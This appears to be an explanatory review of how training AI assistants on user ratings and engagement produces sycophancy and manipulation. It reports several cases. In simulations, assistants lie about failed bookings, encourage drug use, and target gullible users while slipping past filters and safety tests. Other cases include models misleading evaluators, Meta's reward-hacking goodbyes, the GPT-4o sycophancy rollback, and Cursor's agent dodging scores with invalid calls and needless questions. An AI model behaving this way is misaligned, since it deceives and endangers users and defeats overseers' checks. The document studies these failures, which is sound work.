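The size of the rating gap matters only because the test has to detect it. In the example, a version that flatters in 20% of answers gets a thumbs-up 0.6 percentage points more often than one that flatters in 10%. The developer would need about 53,000 ratings of each version for that difference to reach twice its standard error. A provider with many users can therefore select for much smaller differences than a newcomer, whether those differences come from better answers or from flattery.

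Repetition partly makes up for noisy tests. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe how Slingshot AI improved Ash, its mental-health chatbot, without changing the model's weights. In each of eight cycles, AI agents analysed recent conversations and rewrote the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. The company tested up to three new prompts on users for about 48 hours and kept the one with the largest gain in next-day return, if any beat the current prompt. Only two of the cycles produced a result that was convincing by itself. Together, the eight cycles raised next-day return by an estimated 13.2% after a correction for the luck involved in picking winners, compared with 29.4% without it.

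Slingshot excluded candidates that did worse on its safety or sycophancy checks before it compared return rates, so the gain is not evidence that flattery increased. It does show how strongly selection can optimise for a signal that is never used in training. Zhu and colleagues defend using return rates by citing evidence that Ash users who engage more also improve more in their symptoms of depression. That association does not guarantee that a prompt chosen to increase return rates will also improve symptoms.

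Other developers select for engagement too. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes A/B tests of every model update, with success measured mainly by how many users engage and how much active users engage. The system in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) screens candidates even before the live test by predicting whether users will return within six hours. The paper warns that a user's return does not measure whether the conversation was good for them, and that its averages could hide effects on particular groups.

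A/B tests also measure changes in what users ask. According to *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), people adjust their requests to the answers they have received, so two versions of an assistant soon receive different requests. The bakery owner might respond to praise by asking more about dreams and less about accounts. If people give higher ratings in conversations about dreams, the flattering version's ratings rise even if it doesn't answer any given request better. Ignoring the first days of a test can make this distortion worse. But a test that prevented users from adapting would miss real improvements, because people have learned not to ask for things that the old version did badly.

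### The incentive to change the users

An assistant can get better ratings by giving better answers or by making users easier to please. Researchers first studied this problem in recommender systems, which choose the news, videos or products a person sees.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own outputs. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately if it drives away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. This incentive is hidden in the sense that an algorithm trained only on the immediate click will not normally learn to act on it, because the benefit comes later.

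Krueger and colleagues found that selection among algorithms can reveal an incentive to seek later rewards. In one test, a program could give up half a point now to gain a full point on its next turn. Programs trained only for the current turn almost never did so. The researchers then trained many such programs in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Under this selection, programs that gave up the half point often took over, even though each was still trained only for the current turn. In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection made readers' interests change faster and further.

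A/B testing resembles that outer layer of selection. Even if each training update is based on a single answer, a test lasting several weeks favours versions whose early answers make users more dependent or easier to impress later. The effect could be much weaker in practice, because the simulations repeated the selection many times in a simple environment, whereas a developer compares a handful of versions.

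Training for long-term engagement gives a system a direct incentive to change its users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared simulated recommenders and found that one that planned ahead achieved an engagement score of 7.49, while a short-sighted one achieved 5.71. The planner did this partly by moving users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. Measured by users' original preferences, its recommendations scored −0.08, while the short-sighted recommender's scored 1.99. A penalty for shifting preferences raised the planner's score on the original preferences to 6.21 but reduced engagement to 5.28. The researchers designed the simulated users so that manipulating them would increase engagement, so the results show that the incentive can work but don't measure how strong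 it is among real people.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of why planning ahead matters. A system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. Compared with doing nothing, the strategy loses 100 points over one step, breaks even over two and gains 100 over three. More generally, the paper proves that a system maximising the total of the ratings a user gives at each moment will change the user if the changed user gives higher ratings in the long run and the system plans far enough ahead. The proof assumes that the user has just two possible sets of preferences and that the change is predictable and permanent.

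Short planning horizons do not remove the problem. Clickbait gets the next click but loses the reader's trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Ordinary RLHF has a similar weakness, because people rate an answer after it may have influenced them. If the assistant persuades a bakery owner that her rent is affordable, she already believes it when she rates the answer.

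When an assistant is retrained on its users' feedback, any change it has caused in their preferences also affects the next model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses this loop, in which a model's outputs alter what people prefer and those preferences determine which outputs the developer uses for retraining. A developer could avoid rewarding some of this influence by using ratings that people gave before they met the assistant, but this would hold people to views they might have good reason to abandon. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's past, present or possible preferences should count. Every rule either allowed some undesirable influence or was so cautious that the best action was often to do nothing.

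## Experiments with simulated users

The bakery example assumes that training reaches its mathematical optimum. To find out what ratings do to an actual model, researchers have to train one over several rounds. Doing this with real people who are struggling with drugs or gambling would be unethical, so Williams and colleagues used other language models to simulate the users. Their 2024 study was the first detailed demonstration that training on user feedback can produce lies and manipulation as well as flattery.

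### How the simulated users rated

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. The researchers put it in four settings:

- **Therapy talk:** a user describes a harmful temptation, such as theft or heavy drinking, and hopes for approval.
- **Booking help:** the assistant tries to reserve a flight, room, table or ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see.
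- **Advice on risky actions:** an undecided user asks whether to do something harmful, such as skipping their medication.
- **Political questions:** a user asks for the assistant's opinion in words that give away their own.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated roughly 128,000 opening situations. None was repeated within a training run, so the assistant could not succeed by memorising answers.

In each round, the assistant held thousands of conversations of one or two turns. Another model rated its answers on a scale of 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and left out the rest. They then updated the assistant with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method for unpaired ratings. The updated assistant held the next round of conversations, and training continued until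 the average rating stopped rising.

The researchers also used Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the ratings, except in the risky-action setting, where they found it too unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini. The rater's instructions described what the user wanted, which for a susceptible user with a spending problem was the chatbot's approval of overspending. In the risky-action setting, a model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead after reading the advice, and the simulation drew the outcome at random. Users who went ahead enjoyed it, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation.

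The researchers therefore built the bias into the ratings. Their experiment tests whether a safety-trained model learns to exploit such a bias, but it cannot show how common the bias is among real people.

### What the models learned

Before training on user feedback, the model behaved well in almost all conversations, except that it did worse in some about risky actions and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued.

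| Setting | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Discouraged the behaviour and discussed its consequences | Encouraged the behaviour and stopped mentioning consequences |
| Booking help | Told the user about the error | Lied that the booking had worked, cast doubt on the plan, or carried on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on risky actions | Gave mostly sound advice | Left out the dangers, so that far more users went ahead |
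| Political questions | Often agreed with the user | Agreed strongly with even the most extreme views |

In one conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose was thinking of taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained assistant said a small hit was a great idea. In another, it encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that stops the body rejecting the new organ.

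This kind of training can only reinforce answers that the model produces, and a safety-trained model rarely produces unwanted ones. A few rounds were still enough because their effects compound quickly. In the bakery example, if flattery began at one answer in a thousand and each round continued from the latest model, it would make up about 97% of answers after four rounds.

The harmful behaviour also carried over to new settings. A model trained only on risky-action advice consistently lied about bookings when the researchers tested it in that setting. Harmful behaviour also emerged when they repeated the training with Google's Gemma-2 models at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

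In a further test, the researchers let trained models reason on a hidden scratchpad before answering, which the models had not done during training. The reasoning mostly presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme case, the model's notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine, and 19 of 20 answers still recommended it. Some scratchpads openly mentioned exploiting a user's weaknesses, but they are weak evidence of a plan, because the instructions pushed the model to keep searching for deeper motives. The more common reasoning is a bigger problem for a developer who checks a model's reasoning for bad intentions, because it reads like concern for the user.

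### Harm aimed at a small minority

In the runs described so far, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is plausible for failed bookings, which users cannot see, but less so for therapy, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed susceptible users with others who gave better feedback. The assistant received notes on each user, similar to an assistant's memory of earlier conversations. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

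Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harm with them and behave properly with everyone else, as the formula for optimal training predicts. The researchers illustrated this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. One was independent and the other believed the chatbot was infallible, but both sent the same message asking for help with his anger. The assistant praised the independent Mateo for recognising the harm and offered to explore its causes. It told the other Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

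Notes that call someone gullible are an unusually plain cue. In follow-up runs the researchers tried others, with half of the users susceptible:

- When the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target the red ones, and did so faster than with the original notes.
- When there were no notes and the opening messages differed only subtly, the model struggled to tell users apart in one-turn conversations but managed it in two.
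- When the openings were identical, the model had to work from the user's next reply. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

The last result suggests that when a model is bad at recognising susceptible users, some of the harm falls on people who would never have rewarded it. None of these runs shows that subtle cues would be enough if only 2% of users were susceptible.

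*On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, a post about the study, argues that the number of susceptible users matters more than their share of all users, because the model only needs enough examples to learn from. If this is right, a provider with hundreds of millions of users faces a greater risk than a small one, since even a tiny minority of its users would supply plenty of examples.

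### Why safety data and filters fell short

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. They used two public datasets of human judgements about harmful and harmless answers, and raised their share of the training data to as much as 75%. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but did not prevent it.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. In another version, they used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped more than safety data, but no version was clearly best, and combining them did not give the sum of their benefits.

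In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking. One user wanted a pass for a film festival and was worried about reading subtitles. When the ticket tool failed, the assistant did not mention the error. It agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a short film or a trailer first. The filter's input included the failed tool call, and its instructions explicitly described hiding errors as deceptive, yet it still let many such conversations through.

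Filtering also failed in therapy talk and political questions, even though GPT-4o-mini removed most of the harmful conversations. The assistant trained mainly on borderline ones and still learned to behave harmfully. The researchers suggest that the model extrapolated: if slightly more indulgent answers always earn better ratings than slightly stricter ones, training can push the model beyond anything in the data. A developer would then have to correct ratings that favour indulgence among acceptable answers, which is much harder than deleting the unacceptable ones.

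Standard safety tests would not have warned the developer either. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues. One measures how a user's suggested answer affects accuracy on quiz questions. The other measures whether feedback on a poem, argument or maths solution changes when the user says they like it or wrote it. A third test measures how often a model completes sentences in a toxic way. Higher scores are worse.

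| Model | Quiz sycophancy | Feedback sycophancy | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

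The model that lied about bookings scored exactly the same on the tests as it had before training, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same. Adding safety data halved the quiz score and cut toxicity by two-thirds, but the assistant still encouraged harm in therapy conversations. A company that relied on these tests would have thought that the safety data had worked.

The tests miss the problem because they include neither failed bookings nor the cues that mark a susceptible user. One of the researchers guessed, in reply to a comment on the post, that adding those cues to the test prompts would make the scores much worse. A provider can also check answers to its own users' conversations, but outside evaluators usually don't have access to those conversations.

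Newer tests check for manipulation directly. *CogManip* (2026) uses multi-turn conversations in which a language model plays the human, and *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) addresses manipulation aimed at people's vulnerabilities. These tests suit the problem better, but they could still miss a cue as arbitrary as a favourite colour.

### From simulations to real products

There are good reasons to doubt that a commercial assistant would behave this badly. Williams and colleagues concede that some of their settings are unrealistic, since the booking tool always fails and harmful actions lead to better ratings later. They say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does.

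I find this reply convincing for bookings, because tools fail, users often can't see the failure, and a sensible person could thank an assistant for a reservation that was never made. It is weaker for therapy conversations, where the result depends on instructing the rater to want approval. The researchers answer that a small minority of such users would be enough to produce the result, which is true in their simulation if the model can recognise them.

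The models were also small by current standards. A larger model might exploit ratings more skilfully, or its safety training might be harder to undo, and these experiments don't show which effect would be stronger. The researchers expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, but their attempt to train on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not significantly increase harm.

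The biggest difference from commercial practice is that, by default, the experiments used no reward other than the users' ratings. Meta, for example, trained on its heart score alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. The added safety data was a poor substitute for a second reward because it consisted of other conversations, so it didn't penalise the assistant for encouraging a gambler. Using the filtered conversations as bad examples comes closer, but this could only penalise what the filter caught. The experiments therefore show how training on user ratings can affect an assistant when little else in the training counteracts them.

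Williams and colleagues did not run their experiments on real users, which they say would have been costly and ethically difficult. For evidence from people, they cite a study of paid evaluators that appeared at about the same time.

### People misled by trained models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary preference training makes a model correct more often or just more convincing. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs.

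For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from people's judgements of such arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter their own requests and choose between two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness.

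Next, 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
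| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely improved. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the result. The reward was at fault, because when the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often.

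The trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the evaluators' tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but typically failed the evaluator's first test. A detector that reads a model's internal activations had caught deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on these programs.

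The time limits probably made people easier to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words, which hardly anyone can read in three minutes. The programming reward also explicitly favoured partial solutions. But many users spend even less time checking an answer, and they aren't paid to get it right.

Williams and colleagues regard these results as a conservative guide to the effects of user feedback, because a model normally knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it. That seems right for personal advice but is less clear for code, where a user who runs the program for a week will learn more about it than an evaluator can in ten minutes.

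### Later work with simulated users

Developers are taking more practical interest in this kind of training. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes an assistant trained over several turns to maximise the average rating from a simulated user, in order to improve assistants before real people use them. Assistants trained on these ratings outperformed those trained on an outside judge's scores and needed much less computation to train. However, the comparison measured satisfaction, which also rises when an assistant lies about a booking. The same problem occurred in Kongsilp's nightly training.

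One user's feedback can also change how a model behaves for other people. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that ordinary users could cause lasting changes in open models trained with KTO, the method that Williams and colleagues used.

A separate problem is that simulated users may not behave enough like people. *FIGS* (2026) swapped the model that played the user in a sycophancy test and found little difference. One assistant's failure rate stayed between 38% and 42%, and another's between 67% and 72%. The choice of simulator therefore seems to matter little, but all the simulators could differ from people in the same way.

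*PRISM-X* (2026) found such a difference by comparing simulated conversations with real ones. Real people were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more so. In real conversations, sycophancy on one side encouraged it on the other, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so.

These differences could bias the training experiments in either direction. Simulated users who agree too readily may be easier to manipulate than people are, which would exaggerate the danger. But a simulation without mutual escalation could miss harm that builds up over a long conversation. *PRISM-X* measured how users talk, not how they rate, so it is most relevant to the booking and risky-action settings, where a simulated user replied to the assistant. In therapy talk and political questions, the conversation ended after one answer, so the results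 apply to real people only if they would reward that answer as the simulated raters did.

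## Results from live products

Only the companies that run AI assistants can observe how large numbers of real users react to a retrained model. Chai, Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have published accounts of using those reactions to change a product. Each company measured its own results, and outsiders have had little chance to check them. In the table, a round consists of collecting reactions to one version and using them to produce the next.

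| Product | What users' reactions influenced | Control group | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai's chatbots | Which of four replies the user saw | Yes | One, without retraining the chatbot |
| Meta AI | Training | Yes | One |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Training and the decision to release | Only in the test before release | One update |
| Cursor Tab | Training | None reported | Many, number unpublished |
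| Cursor Composer | Training | Yes, in one published comparison | Many, number unpublished |
| Meta's AI characters | Choice of training examples and releases | Yes, for each version | Eight |

### Chai's engagement experiments

Chai runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make these chatbots more engaging without asking anyone to rate them. They used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, which they had trained further on novels because ordinary conversation data made it dull.

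The researchers then trained small reward models on users' behaviour. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and a third whether both would happen. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. Chai tested each reward model on a separate group of new users, gave another group the chatbot without a reward model, and followed all the groups for 30 days.

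| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes in retention have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. They are relative to the control group's retention, so if 10% of that group had stayed, a 30% increase would mean 13% stayed. Irvine and colleagues don't give the underlying rates.

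The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest benefit for retention. A company that chose a reward model by conversation length alone would therefore have made the wrong choice, even commercially.

Deliberate ratings were less useful. Users gave four stars, the top mark, to 84.3% of the replies they rated, so most of the information was in the low ratings. A reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length, while models trained to predict at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9 to 10%.

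Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data lengthened conversations by about another 11 percentage points, with no sign of levelling off at 24 million examples. A tenfold increase in the reward model's size added only 5 points. This partly supports the claim that a company with more users can build a better product, although each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much data as the last.

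Choosing among four replies limits how far a chatbot's behaviour can move. If 10% of its replies are flattering, a set of four will include at least one flattering reply 34% of the time, so even a reward model that always scores flattery highest cannot raise the rate above 34%. Chai got its 30% gain in retention despite this limit on the method. Irvine and colleagues did not examine whether the chosen replies were more flattering, or whether the people who stayed were better off for it. Their paper is also unfinished in places, with "X%" where some results should be.

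### Hearts on Meta AI

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is the cleanest published test of training on user feedback, because it compared three versions of one assistant that differed only in the weight given to the heart score. To choose a signal, Han and colleagues examined whether people's reactions on their first day with Meta AI predicted whether they would still be using it 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for first-day use. A share of answers with a heart that was ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because of these results.

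The link between hearts and retention is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may both give it hearts and come back. Users put a heart on about 0.1% of messages, so a ten-percentage-point increase is far more than training could achieve. The largest gain in the experiment would raise that rate from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, this would increase the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

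The heart model predicted hearts well. Given one answer that had received a heart and one that had not, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, giving the heart score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same. Each run took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

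| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is solid, but the 9.7% gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if every prompt were independent, although some users send many prompts and a few may give most of the hearts.

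Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% at the lower heart weight and 16% at the higher one. The zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary, so the difference between two scores is more informative than a percentage. If these are the model's raw scores, the gap of 0.25 at the higher weight means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time. At the lower weight, they would be almost evenly split. The share of unsafe answers rose by a little over one percentage point in both versions, although one had three times the heart weight of the other.

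The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The answers hardly changed in length. The largest gains in hearts came from role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where ratings are a poor guide to the quality of advice.

The assistant also learned to say goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data an answer containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average answer to have one. In one example, a user greeted the assistant, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time.

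Han and colleagues classify the version with a weight of 0.1 as free of visible reward hacking because it didn't repeat its goodbyes like this. But "bye" was nearly three times as common in that version as in the original, so the same habit was already present at the lower weight, in a form that users would be less likely to notice. Both heart-trained versions also asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

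Chai's reward models favoured replies that kept people talking, while Meta's favoured replies that ended the conversation. The difference comes from when each signal occurs. Han and colleagues acknowledge that goodbyes may please users in the short run but reduce their engagement later. Their live test counted hearts, and they did not report retention or measure whether the assistant agreed with false beliefs or approved of bad plans. The experiment shows that training on user feedback changes an assistant's manner and can make it less helpful, but it provides no direct evidence of the lies and manipulation that Williams and colleagues found in simulations.

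### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

The candidate model generally did well in automated tests, including tests of its behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some experienced staff who tried it by hand said it felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it did not require candidates to pass a sycophancy test before release and had not told its testers to look for the problem. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned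 malicious users, so they would not have covered someone asking for reassurance about a bad decision.

OpenAI therefore chose good numbers over a few people's unease. The staff's objections may have been more serious than the company's account suggests. *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, Slashdot's summary of the investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that OpenAI overruled the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

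OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported an announcement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Over the next two days OpenAI monitored users' reactions. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce this behaviour. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

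OpenAI published a short explanation that week and a longer one on 2 May. It knows first-hand what it changed, which tests it ran and what it decided. Its account of the cause, that the combined changes weakened the primary reward, is more tentative. In what it called an early assessment, it wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

OpenAI could have tested this explanation by repeating the training without the thumbs reward and comparing the two models, but it has published no such comparison. The rollback doesn't show whether the thumbs reward was responsible, because it removed all the changes at once. OpenAI also hasn't published a measurement of how much more sycophantic the new version was than the old one. The incident is therefore good evidence that a company can release a badly sycophantic model after favourable user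 tests, but weaker evidence that training on thumbs ratings made the model sycophantic.

The two explanations also differ on how new the use of thumbs data was. In its first statement, OpenAI said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals to shape its models, and blamed the update on too much attention to short-term feedback. In the longer account, it described the reward based on thumbs as an addition. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the data in another way. If earlier versions had learned from thumbs without much trouble, the problem may have been how strongly the new reward counted or what it was combined with. Outsiders cannot tell without the reward weights.

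Test users liked a model that caused a public outcry within days. One possible explanation is that averages can hide a minority's alarm, and even 0.1% of 500 million weekly users is half a million people. Some test users may also have needed longer to notice the flattery. OpenAI said that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). The records may provide more evidence, and any internal tests of the separate changes would show much more about the cause than OpenAI's public statements do.

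### Coding assistants that never stop training

Cursor's products are well suited to learning from users because programmers often find out quickly whether code works. They are also the case with the fastest updates. If Cursor updated Composer, its programming agent, every five hours for a year, it would make more than 1,700 updates.

Cursor updates its autocomplete model, Tab, on an even shorter cycle, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that this training produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from removing suggestions that users would have rejected. Fewer unwanted suggestions help users concentrate, but that is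 not the same as writing better code. Cursor doesn't say whether it compared the two models in a randomised test.

Cursor begins each Composer cycle by collecting billions of tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) from users' interactions with the current version. Its software converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark of programming tasks, and releases it if there are no serious setbacks.

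Composer learned two ways to raise its score without doing better work. One involved the tool calls it makes during a task, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example didn't lower its score as a failure would have. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results.

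Tab can also avoid a low score by showing nothing, which scores better than a rejected suggestion. Cursor designed it this way because programmers often prefer no suggestion to a wrong one. But Cursor had accidentally let Composer avoid low scores by making broken calls, which left users without the work they had asked for.

Composer's other hack was asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. This was harder to spot because clarifying questions are often useful. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have kept falling.

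Both tricks exploited gaps in how Cursor turned behaviour into a score, rather than flattering or deceiving the person giving the rating, which might be called feedback gaming. A company could therefore still have this problem even if it removed every bias from its users' judgements.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder in a live product than in a simulation, because users who need to finish their work will complain. They write that raising the reward leads to a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. I think this is right about faults that programmers notice, but it is less convincing for faults they miss, and whether the reward captures what users want is in doubt. One of Cursor's measures is whether an edit stays in the user's code, but code with a hidden error can stay there for months. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, training made faulty programs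 more likely to pass the few tests that evaluators wrote.

The gains in Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5 may also have more than one cause. Users kept more of the new version's edits and complained less, but it also responded 10.3% faster. When Chai deliberately slowed its chatbot by a second, conversations became 3% shorter, so some of Composer's users may have been less dissatisfied simply because they waited less. Cursor does not say how many five-hour updates separated the two versions, so the test cannot show how much each update contributed, or whether later updates helped as much as earlier ones.

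### Eight rounds with Meta's AI characters

*CharacterFlywheel* reports the most detailed published trial over several rounds. It covers 15 versions of the model behind another Meta product, on which people create AI characters and talk to them through Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta launched the product in July 2024 and released eight more versions of the model between August 2024 and March 2025. It compared each of these with the version then in use by randomly assigning users to one or the other and following them for a week, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

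In the table, breadth is roughly the share of users active on a given day, and depth is how much those users engaged. The last column shows how often a reward model preferred the new version's answers to the old version's in conversations taken from users.

| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | Preferred by reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% |
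| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% |
| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% |
| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% |

Meta counts seven of the eight versions as improvements on both measures, although version 8 reduced breadth slightly, by an amount within the margin of error. If the gains multiply, breadth rose by about a fifth over the eight rounds and depth by about three-quarters. The true totals are probably smaller, because users may respond to a new version partly because it is new, and a week may be too short for that to wear off. *When Both Sides Adapt* lists this novelty effect among the problems of such tests. Meta also added image generation in versions 9 and 10, which seems to account for most or all of their gains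 in breadth.

The trial does not isolate the effect of training on user feedback. Meta's main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which answers were more engaging, often in conversations taken from the live product. Meta also built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a thumbs-up or leave some other reaction. It used the first two predictions as additional scores when choosing which answers to train on, but kept them out of the reinforcement learning because they were too easy to exploit.

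The thumbs-up model had the same weakness as the heart model. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. They also tended to leave clarifying questions unrated and give the final answer a thumbs-up, so the model favoured long answers over questions. The proportion of good ratings varied greatly between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images, so a reward model could score well by recognising the type without judging the answer. It could also credit the last answer for the user's satisfaction with earlier messages.

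*PushGen* (2025) describes a similar concern about a system that writes push notifications for videos. People click more when a notification mentions a celebrity or a specific number, so a model trained on clicks might start to invent such details. The developers therefore used a reward model only to choose among notifications the system had already written, and left reinforcement learning for later.

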